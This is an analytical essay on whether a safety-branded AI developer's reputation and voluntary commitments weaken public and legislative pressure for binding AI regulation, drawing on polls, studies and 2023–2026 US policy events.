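# How an AI company known for safety could weaken pressure for binding rules

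## The claim and what it has to show

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models. It is one of a few frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Lawmakers tend to define this group by scale. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Anthropic's own framework for a federal law also sets financial thresholds, covering a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

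Former employees of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, with Dario Amodei as chief executive, and gave safety as their reason. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the original plan, which was to build the technology carefully, publish the safety methods, argue for public guardrails, and so make the whole industry safer. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The resulting reputation for safety has survived considerable criticism. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, covered a week in which safety campaigners were attacking the company, but still introduced it as "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab". Anthropic is therefore the main example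 of a safety-branded lab, an AI developer whose public identity rests on being more careful than its rivals.

Critics argue that an AI company's reputation for being careful can make binding law on AI less likely, or weaker when it comes, whatever the company intends. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft federal bill Anthropic circulated in Washington could close a rare opening for strong legislation, "forestalling stronger regulation in future". This claim is partly counterfactual. To support it, a critic has to identify a mechanism, say where in the lawmaking process it operates, and say what would have happened otherwise.

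### Promises and laws since 2023

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise about its own conduct. No authority can enforce the promise directly, though consumer-protection law can punish a company that deceives the public about what it does. A binding rule is a legal duty that a public authority can enforce with penalties. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 contain one idea in both forms. He wants a law that makes developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to improve future ones. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day wait of its own. The company can shorten or abandon that wait whenever it likes, but if Congress enacted the longer one, a regulator could penalize a developer that ignored it. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban superintelligent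 AI outright, replied to Amodei's essay, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

In the United States, industry promises came first, and little else has followed at the federal level. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, policy under President Donald Trump has relied mainly on industry pledges and executive orders, and Congress had yet to pass an AI law by October 2026. Broadband Breakfast gives dates for the main federal steps from July 2025 on. The states and the European Union have gone further, though they have sometimes reversed course. Colorado, for example, retreated from its own law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

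| Date | Voluntary commitments | Laws, and attempts to make or block them |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies, Anthropic among them, make safety commitments at the White House | |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign safety commitments at a summit in Seoul | Colorado enacts a broad AI Act |
| August 2024 | | The EU's AI Act enters into force |
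| September 2024 | | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a frontier safety bill |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes a voluntary code of practice to accompany its law | The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws |
| August 2025 | | EU duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
| September 2025 | | California enacts SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers |
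| December 2025 | | New York enacts the RAISE Act, with effect from 2027; an executive order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws |
| March 2026 | | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| May 2026 | | Colorado replaces its AI Act with a lighter, notice-based law |
| July 2026 | | Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act in the House |
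| August 2026 | | The European Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models begins |
| September 2026 | AI companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | |
| October 2026 | | Politico publishes Anthropic's draft federal bill |
| November 2026 | Anthropic says it has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | Democrats win both houses of Congress; Trahan outlines a revised FRONTIER Act |

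Trahan's revision would narrow the bill's use of preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. The bill as she and Obernolte introduced it would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Her November 19 outline would preserve any state law that protects people more than the federal law does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that Obernolte, a Republican, has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. States were still legislating without a comprehensive federal law as of December 2, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on a debate in Washington.

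### From public concern to an enacted law

Pressure for binding rules is better understood as a sequence of five stages than as a single quantity. The stages are public concern about AI, campaigning by organised groups in response to that concern, officials' willingness to act, the text of a bill, and enactment. The first three make up the demand for regulation. The last two are what legislators supply in response, and supply can fall well short of demand.

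Each link has an example from late 2026. On concern, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined AI with data centers, some of those voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills rather than dangerous models. On campaigning, Lau and colleagues mention that the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, called for mandatory incident reporting and for government power to halt models that pose catastrophic risks. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which is some evidence of willingness. Trahan's revision is an example of a change of text.

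Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes legislation in the United States as largely stalled, weeks after an election in which AI mattered to many voters. Even a drafted bill with a willing sponsor can fail. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems, but he withdrew it. Keith reports that Fiefia will bring it back.

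Influence also runs backwards along the chain, from the text of a bill to a campaign. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates campaigned against Anthropic's draft in October and that the company said it would revise it.

Critics of safety-branded labs have told four different causal stories about where a careful company could weaken the chain.

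- *Trust spillover*: people who trust one careful company extend the trust to the whole industry (a halo effect) and worry less, so the story acts on public concern.
- *Forestalling*: voluntary action by companies makes a law look unnecessary, which acts on campaigning and on officials' willingness.
- *Information capture*: officials who depend on the company for technical knowledge come to see the problem and its remedies as the company sees them, which acts mainly on the text of bills.
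- *Commitment ceiling*: what companies have already promised becomes the most that lawmakers ask, which acts on the text and on the bargaining that precedes enactment.

The same evidence bears differently on each story a critic might have in mind. The exit poll is hard to reconcile with a strong version of trust spillover, because if Anthropic's reputation has been calming the public, it has not calmed it very much. A weaker version is still possible, since concern might have been even higher without it. The poll has little bearing on information capture or the commitment ceiling, because an alarmed electorate could push Congress into passing a law that requires little more of companies than they already do.

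### Compared with what?

Each of these stories depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the cause in question. Critics often leave it unstated or shift between several.

One comparison is with a world in which Anthropic does not exist, which removes its models, its competitive pressure on other developers, its safety research and its lobbying all at once. Another is with a world in which the company has the same models and lobbyists, but nobody thinks of it as especially careful. A third keeps the reputation but removes the commitments, so people still trust Anthropic even though it has published no scaling policy and made no pledges. The third is a little artificial, because a reputation for caution might not last long without commitments to support it, but it is the one that isolates the effect of the commitments.

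To test for trust spillover, we need to compare Anthropic with the same company without its reputation for safety. For forestalling and the commitment ceiling, the comparison should mostly remove its commitments instead. It is harder to choose a comparison for information capture. If Anthropic did not exist, congressional staff might get their technical advice from university researchers or from another developer with less interest in safety law.

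Whether Anthropic's draft bill looks strong depends on what it is compared with. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it could foresee an imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge first. The draft would also override some state laws on frontier AI. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done. In the same comments, he judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the best text already in Congress.

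In the one of the three worlds where Anthropic never existed, the draft would not exist either. The FRONTIER Act, which according to Crowell & Moring would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model by emergency order, would then have one fewer weaker competitor. But the state laws that the draft would override would also have one fewer supporter among the frontier developers. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei counts SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass. Whether American law would be stronger or weaker without Anthropic depends on how much that help mattered, which a list of endorsements cannot show.

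Without Anthropic's reputation for safety, the same draft would have reached Capitol Hill as an ordinary industry proposal. Staff would probably have discounted it more heavily, which is the critics' point, but campaigners would have had less to be angry about. Hashim complains that the draft makes Anthropic's "safety-first pitch ring hollow", which nobody could say of a company without such a pitch. Within days Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, promised to revise the language on state laws. So the reputation may have led staff to take the draft more seriously, but it also gave opponents a standard to hold the company to.

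The draft would look much the same if the commitments alone were removed. Cimino said that the draft's harm thresholds came directly from California law, in a statement quoted at length in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The requirement to go through a court, which drew some of the sharpest criticism, restrains the government and does not copy anything a company had promised to do.

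In this one example, the company's commitments look nearly harmless, its reputation both weakens and strengthens pressure for binding rules, and the effect of its existence is unknown. Later events don't support the critics much either. A month after the leak, the leading House bill moved towards stronger protection of state laws, the opposite of what Hashim feared. But the midterm elections fell in between, and they may be enough to explain the shift without the backlash.

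### Effect without intent

None of the four stories requires anyone to act in bad faith. Voters' trust in one company can spread to its rivals even if nobody at any of the companies wants it to. A legislator can put off a bill because a sincere promise reassured her. An engineer who gives a congressional office an honest view of what model testing can achieve still shapes the resulting bill. Lawmakers can copy a company's sincere commitment into law and require nothing more.

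Arguments about the October draft did not separate motive from effect. Hashim saw business interests winning out over safety. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concluded in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic is more afraid that the government will enforce rules against Anthropic than that it will be unable to enforce them against everyone. Bullock, quoted in the same post, offered a more forgiving explanation: the draft is weakest on rulemaking and emergency shutdown, the powers a hostile president could most easily use against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry about this. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as CNA recounts.

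Even if Bullock's reading is right and the motive was understandable, or even decent, the draft would still give the Commerce Department no power to set standards for the evaluators who check AI companies. Motive helps predict what Anthropic will ask for next, but it doesn't change the effect a text has once it becomes law.

Separating intent from effect protects companies as well as critics, because wanting to weaken a law doesn't show that anyone weakened it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, at a hearing and then asked the governor to veto it. He signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast.

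### The company's case

Anthropic tells its critics that a leading developer can win rules and set norms that an outsider could not. Hashim is hostile to the draft bill but fairly describes the political half of this argument, which is that a company at the front of the field gains a place in Washington's policy discussions and can use it to argue for policy that matches the danger.

Amodei describes the other half, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He adds that published safety techniques can spread to other developers, and that published analyses of risk improve public oversight.

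This is useful for lawmaking because it demonstrates that a company can comply with a rule and stay in business. A developer that opposes a rule can say that compliance would cripple its business, but that objection is weaker if a competitor already complies. The current test is embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with access much like an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting them, and it has begun working with some. Amodei points out that the White House accord advocated similar steps across the industry. These efforts set norms but have not yet produced a binding rule.

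Anthropic also explains why it did not ask for more sooner. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei argues, the risks were too unclear for detailed rules, and a premature law might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, expecting the evidence to guide stricter rules later. By June 2026 he thought it was time for those stricter rules. He proposed that qualified third parties test the largest models for risks in four areas (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three), and that the government have the power to block a model that fails. He based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

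In November he went further and asked for limits on the pace of development. InfoCom reports that he wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and that he thinks a single company could endanger the public by backing away from its voluntary commitments. A company whose chief executive writes this is not offering its promises as a substitute for law, at least not openly.

The case's central claim is that overall risk is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. This is the comparison with a world without the company, one of the three, and it concerns risk rather than law. The claim could be true even if the company's reputation had weakened legislation, provided the safety research did enough good to make up for it. The evidence on law is mostly the company's own list of bills it supported, which simplifies the history. For example, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder,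 publicly criticised the RAISE Act in 2025 after New York's legislature had passed it.

Mowshowitz raises a different objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that a company racing at the front draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practice and one towards superintelligence, and that safety practice is still nowhere near good enough to justify the trade. He also notes Amodei's concession that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If that holds for influence over law as well, a company in second place could still get some of the political benefit, though Amodei does not say how much it would lose.

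## How trust in one company could lower concern about the whole industry

In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike published a study of how army officers rated their men. The officers had to score physique, intelligence, leadership and character separately, but men who scored well on one quality scored well on the others more often than Thorndike thought plausible. He called this a halo, because an officer's general impression of a man influenced every score.

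In a 2007 book, the management scholar Phil Rosenzweig described the same habit in business writing. He argued that journalists and researchers admire a company's strategy, culture and leadership while its profits are high, then fault much the same qualities once profits drop. A halo effect occurs when a favourable impression of one trait or company raises judgements of other traits or companies without separate evidence.

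### Halo, spillover and contrast

A halo effect can stay within a single company. Someone who hears that Anthropic tests its models for help with biological weapons may conclude that its chatbot is also accurate and hard to misuse, although the tests are weak evidence of either. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, makes a roughly similar complaint. She says that Anthropic marketed itself with a "veneer of safety", while its safety policy concentrated from the start on possible future catastrophes and neglected the harm that chatbots do now, such as ordinary errors. Criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes, for example. If Khlaaf is right, Anthropic's safety work is narrower than people assume when they credit the company with safety in general. But her criticism is about how Anthropic markets itself, and it would hold even if nobody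 thought better of OpenAI or Google because of Anthropic.

Trust spillover happens only if a good opinion of one company also improves people's opinion of its competitors, which would make the industry seem to need less oversight. In a contrast effect, one careful company instead makes the others look worse. This could strengthen the case for a law, because people would see the others' carelessness as a choice.

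Some people who fear an AI catastrophe make the spillover argument explicitly. They grant that Anthropic cares more about safety than its rivals do, but think it still cares far too little. They worry that the difference gives everyone a false sense of security that keeps good regulation from passing. The argument has four premises.

1. People know Anthropic as a careful company.
2. They extend that judgement to AI developers in general.
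3. Because they trust developers more, they think AI less dangerous.
4. Because they think AI less dangerous, they ask less firmly for binding rules.

All four premises must be true of the same people. The argument doesn't apply to a voter who admires Anthropic but distrusts the rest of the industry, because the second premise is false for that voter. It also doesn't apply to a voter who trusts the whole industry but has never heard of Anthropic.

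### Who knows Anthropic, and for what

Much of the American public barely knows the company. According to Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 51% of 1,690 adults had heard of Claude, against 90% for ChatGPT and 83% for Google's Gemini. Amodei is less well known than Claude. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) summarises an April poll of 2,000 adults in which 50% were not familiar with him, 24% had no view either way, 13% viewed him unfavourably and 12% viewed him favourably.

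People who have heard of a company also may not think it is careful. The polling firm co/efficient came closest to asking about this in May, when it asked 1,566 registered voters which of eight technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. According to *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a press release from Veleonis, the advisory firm that published the results, 59% chose none of them or were unsure. Google led with 10%, so at most 10% chose Anthropic, which was also on the list.

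Polls differ on whether Anthropic has a good reputation. Axios (2026) placed Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th in its ranking of the reputations of America's most visible brands. But in the poll that Veleonis published, voters viewed Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and X/xAI negatively, by margins of 20 to 42 points. One possible reason is that brand rankings tend to rely on people who already know the company they are rating, whereas a general voter poll also includes people reacting to the idea of an AI company. Young adults are even more negative. In a survey by CNBC and Generation Lab in August, more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). Roughly 70% distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI, so Anthropic's reputation for safety did not visibly increase this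 group's trust in Amodei.

Some people may admire Anthropic for something other than safety testing. Axios reports that the company angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A voter who liked that refusal has also learned that governments might want AI for surveillance, which is unlikely to reassure them.

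The premise that people know Anthropic as careful therefore looks weak for the general public but more plausible for a smaller group. In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) writes that engineers, safety researchers, corporate buyers and investors are the people who take Anthropic's talk of catastrophic risk as a sign of diligence. She adds that they were arguably always going to trust its motives.

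### From one company to the industry

People do seem to lump AI developers together to some extent, but mostly in distrust. The voters in the Veleonis release viewed all four companies known mainly for AI or social media negatively, but viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively by an average of 20 points. Google and Microsoft also develop AI, so their better standing probably comes from older products such as search and office software. More than two-thirds of the young adults in the CNBC survey also distrusted each of seven technology chiefs, according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers, as Poll Shows Massive Distrust* (2026).

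At the end of 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans through the polling company YouGov. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about how to build and deploy AI, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*. If Anthropic's reputation has been raising trust in the whole industry, it has done so from a very low level.

Some experimental evidence suggests that good news about one kind of AI carries over to views of another, although the experiment did not involve company reputations. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) recruited Americans online and kept 2,142 after removing inattentive ones. A control group read nothing, and the others each read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Two favourable texts described how AI could save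 energy in buildings, and two unfavourable ones described how much electricity AI consumes. Each text credited its information to either a scientist or a news article.

The favourable texts were only about buildings, yet people who read them became 8 points more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, on a scale from −100 to 100. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 2% of the time. Brodeur and colleagues infer that consumers group quite different technologies together as AI. If so, a good impression of one developer might also spread to the rest.

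The unfavourable texts, however, lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by 10.5 points, while the favourable ones raised them by 1.8, too little to distinguish from no effect. The researchers warn that wording may explain the difference, because the unfavourable texts were about AI in general. Still, if the same pattern holds for company reputations, a scandal at one developer would hurt its competitors more than a developer's caution would help them.

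Evidence for a contrast effect, in which comparison with Anthropic hurts OpenAI's reputation, is thinner. Anthropic ranked 53 places above OpenAI in the Axios list, and voters in the Veleonis poll gave Amodei a net rating of −33 and Altman −51. These results show that people distinguish between the companies, but side-by-side ratings can't show whether OpenAI would have a better reputation if Anthropic were not there for comparison.

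Anthropic does have a commercial reason to want to be seen as safer than its competitors. Gioino notes that its safety-first position has assured corporate buyers that its models carry less risk than competitors' models. It would lose that advantage if buyers decided that all developers were equally careful, so any spillover of trust to other companies weakens its sales pitch.

### Trust, perceived risk and support for rules

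*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest test of the last two premises. It analysed a nationally representative survey of 1,099 American adults from mid-2023. Its score for trust in AI companies combined three questions: how far people trusted companies, whether they trusted the creators of large language models to put safety over profits, and whether they trusted the creators of an AI to control all its current and future versions. It then examined support for two policies, slowing down AI development and banning some advanced AI.

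The table gives Bullock and colleagues' main results in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. Each figure is the difference in support that goes with a one-unit difference in an attitude, among people who are alike on everything else in the calculation. The researchers ran the calculation once without perceived risk and once with it.

| Attitude | Slowing AI, without perceived risk | Slowing AI, with perceived risk | Ban, without perceived risk | Ban, with perceived risk |
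|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Perceived risk | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |

People who trusted AI companies were less supportive of both slowing AI and bans, as the spillover argument predicts. After controlling for perceived risk, the link between company trust and support for slowing AI shrinks by about half, and the link with support for bans disappears. This is what we would expect if trust lowers support by making AI seem less risky. Bullock and colleagues also suggest that trust in the private sector may matter most through its effect on perceived risk.

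The figures would look the same if the influence ran the other way. Someone who finds AI harmless for an unrelated reason has little cause to distrust its makers or slow them down. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish cause and effect from their data. They also cannot rule out that some of the pattern comes from asking everything in a single survey. Five of the six policy statements favoured restriction and all four risk statements described AI as harmful, so people who tend to agree with any statement would appear both afraid of AI and in favour of restriction.

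The survey also had no question about Anthropic. It asked about companies in general, and its question about safety and profits used OpenAI as the example. The figures show that trust in the industry goes with less support for restriction, but they cannot show that one company's reputation for caution produces that trust.

A newer and larger survey seems to contradict them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.28. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw the reverse. Trust in technology firms made no significant difference. High-trust people scored 0.13 points higher than low-trust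 people, which is the opposite direction from what the spillover argument implies. In an alternative analysis that only separated people who scored 5 or more from everyone else, the positive link between trust and support for regulation was somewhat clearer, at a little over twice its margin of statistical error.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks because Lundgren and Tallberg accounted for perceived risk when measuring the effect of trust, so they were in effect comparing trusting and distrusting people who worried equally about AI. If trust reduces support for regulation by reducing worry, this comparison leaves that effect out. The link between company trust and bans disappeared in the 2023 data for the same reason. The outcomes also differ, since agreeing that AI "requires regulation" is a milder commitment than wanting to slow it down, and someone who trusts the companies might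 happily accept light rules.

Trust may have more influence on people's views about who should write the rules. In another part of the survey, each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals and chose one from each pair. The proposals differed in their aim, in whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and in whether they would apply nationally or internationally. People with high trust in technology companies slightly preferred proposals developed by governments, but less strongly than people with low trust did. Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this comparison in advance and present it as exploratory. It addresses the critics' worry more directly than the general question does, because someone can favour regulation while leaving the companies to design it.

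The best supported part of the argument is that people who see AI as more dangerous are more likely to want rules for it. The two surveys above support this, as does a poll of 1,330 American citizens from early 2026, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). Among people who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country, 83% said that government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 57% of those who expected good and bad in equal measure. Even among those who expected a very positive impact, 43% said so.

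Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned people to read different texts, so their results give some evidence about cause. The favourable texts raised belief in AI's environmental benefits by 20.5 points. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, which averaged 41.7 points in the control group, fell by 4.2 points. They report this fall in their abstract as a finding, but a fall that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold even on a lenient test that looks only for falls. The favourable text that cited a news article lowered support by 6.0 points, and the unfavourable texts raised it by 5.4 points. Both of these results met the 5% threshold.

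Support for regulation moved about a fifth as far as the belief behind it, in both directions. That suggests a large change in how harmful people think AI is would only modestly change how much regulation they want. But the comparison with a company's reputation is loose, because the texts were about energy, and people answered within minutes of reading them and learned nothing about any particular developer's conduct.

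Anthropic's precautions also focus on different dangers from those people fear most. In its own survey, 64% of Americans worried that AI would take people's jobs and 56% that people would lose the ability to think for themselves. Fear of a rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27%. A frontier safety framework mostly addresses dangers of that kind. Someone worried about losing their job will find little comfort in knowing that a company has tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, so trust in that testing relieves less fear than the argument assumes.

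### When warnings raise the alarm

Anthropic's reputation for caution rests partly on frequent public warnings, which may frighten people more than the caution reassures them. Gioino argues in Fortune that when Amodei associates his company with safety, he implies that the whole AI industry is unsafe. She compares this with airline advertising, citing research by the historian Richard Popp. He found that by the 1930s airline advertisers avoided pictures of mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work, because any of these might make a reader think of a crash.

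In the 1980s, Pan Am broke the airline industry's taboo against advertising safety by promoting its security during a wave of hijacking and bombing threats. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, said the disaster finally persuaded the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

Anthropic's advertising has raised concerns about AI rather than calmed them. One television advertisement opened on a burning house, then showed facial recognition in a crowd, a person sleeping on the street and rows of tombstones, while a narrator asked whether AI can be trusted. Altman said he had thought it was satire. Gioino thinks general viewers came away thinking that every AI company, including Anthropic, was bringing about a dystopia.

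She regards this as a marketing mistake. It could benefit anyone who wants binding rules, since an advertisement that reduces goodwill toward the industry may also add to public demand for regulation. But her case rests on the analogy, and she has no data on how viewers reacted. She cites polls in which opinion of AI has worsened, such as a Gallup survey where nearly half of adults under 30 said that AI does more harm than good, but many other things happened over the same period. Axios attributes Americans' apprehension to executives' predictions of job losses, as well as to data centres, energy costs, misuse of AI and government overreach.

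Amodei rejects the idea that warnings are to blame. In a post that Gioino describes, Amodei wrote that people think badly of AI because the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases. Common Dreams reports that he also called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust", with causes that go back decades. If he is right, his company's behaviour has had little influence on public concern in either direction, which would weaken both the spillover argument and Gioino's argument.

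Disclosures about particular models can also support arguments for legislation. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a vetted group of partners working on defence access to Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes that decision in the background to a poll on mandatory safety standards, alongside figures on how fast AI capabilities are growing. If Anthropic had released the model quietly or said nothing about it, the pollsters would have had less to cite. The report does not separate voters who had heard of Mythos from those who had not, so we cannot tell whether the news changed anyone's mind.

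### High support does not rule out a halo

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters found large majorities for binding rules when respondents had to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The wording probably raised support in the first result, because the option with mandatory standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control. Support for oversight was lower on other questions but never fell below 59%. The Annenberg poll, which did not force a choice between policies, had similar results, with 65% saying that government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% saying too much.

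Like the exit poll from the midterm elections, these majorities don't rule out a weak halo effect. If 65% of voters prefer required review today, the figure might have been 66% or 75% had nobody thought of Anthropic as careful. Neither the AI Policy Institute's poll nor Annenberg's can show which, because neither compares people who trust Anthropic with similar people who do not.

A rough calculation suggests that the effect is small. Suppose that the 12% of Americans who view Amodei favourably all think his company is careful, and that this raises their trust in AI companies by a full standard deviation, which is generous. Suppose also that the figure of −0.27 from the 2023 survey is a causal effect. Average support for slowing AI would then fall by 0.12 × 0.27, or about 0.03 standard deviations. That is 0.05 points on the seven-point scale that Bullock and colleagues used, too little for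 an ordinary poll of a thousand people to detect. This gives the critics little support, because a change too small for polls to detect is also unlikely to worry a politician who reads them.

A halo could also make people feel less strongly about regulation without changing whether they support it. Calling a representative's office or changing one's vote takes more conviction than choosing mandatory standards in a survey. A voter who believes that at least one company is handling the problem might still choose regulation in a survey and then give it no more thought. It is hard to tell from the polls on mandatory rules how many voters are in that position.

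People who distrust AI companies' leaders don't always strongly support regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters aged 18 to 34 were the least worried about AI, with 41% more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those over 65. They were also less supportive of binding rules, and only 50% preferred required review to voluntary review. Yet CNBC found that more than three in four people in this age group distrust Amodei. It did not survey older adults, who may distrust him even more. But if distrust does so little to raise young adults' support for rules, trust may do equally little to lower it.

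Low trust in government may weaken pressure for binding rules more than trust in any company does. In the poll that Veleonis published, 58% of voters favoured more federal regulation of AI, but 83% did not trust Congress to regulate it responsibly. Bullock and colleagues found that support for restrictions tended to be higher among people who trusted government and lower among people who trusted companies, and the two associations were about equally strong. A voter who wants rules but expects Congress to handle them badly may put little pressure on anyone, whatever she thinks of Anthropic.

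The argument would be stronger if it concerned a few influential people instead of the electorate. Lundgren and Tallberg compared respondents who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs with respondents who had none of these. The first group cared less about putting safety ahead of innovation, which fits the idea of an elite reassured by the companies. But it also had a stronger preference than everyone else for governments, not companies, to write the rules, which is hard to reconcile with that idea. Legislators and their staff are a much smaller group, and a larger share of them have dealt with Anthropic directly.

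## How voluntary action could make a law seem unnecessary

In November 2018 JUUL, then the largest American maker of e-cigarettes, stopped selling its sweet and fruity flavours in shops, though no law required it to. Malhotra (2019), who teaches at Stanford's business school, thought the company was trying to prevent something stricter, such as a ban on every flavour. If so, the relief lasted little more than a year. In January 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it would act against fruit and mint cartridges.

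Malhotra, who has tested forestalling in experiments with two colleagues, describes it as a signal to citizens, activists and politicians that an industry is dealing with a problem itself, so they don't need to work to regulate it.

Unlike a halo effect, forestalling works through what firms do, so it can succeed even if people dislike them. A Senate aide who dislikes Anthropic could learn that it lets outsiders test its models and reasonably conclude that a law requiring outside tests would change little at the company. Dislike still matters indirectly, since people who distrust a company may not believe that it keeps its promises. Public trust in AI companies is very low, so a promise alone probably reassures few voters. Forestalling is more plausible among campaigners and officials, who have the time to find out what a company has done and who decide whether to fight for a bill.

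### The cost of organising

Economists worked out the theory for pollution. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the observation that people who would benefit from a law must spend effort and money to get it passed. They have to find one another, learn the subject, raise money and lobby. Firms can take advantage of this burden. In outline, the model has three steps.

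1. The firms in an industry choose a voluntary standard, which may be zero.
2. The public sees the standard and decides whether to pay the cost of organising.
3. If the public organises, a law follows and replaces the voluntary standard. If it does not, the voluntary standard remains.

The firms look ahead when they choose. An established company usually keeps a competitor out of its market by making entry less rewarding, for example by threatening a price war. The firms similarly keep the public out of politics by giving it some of what it wants.

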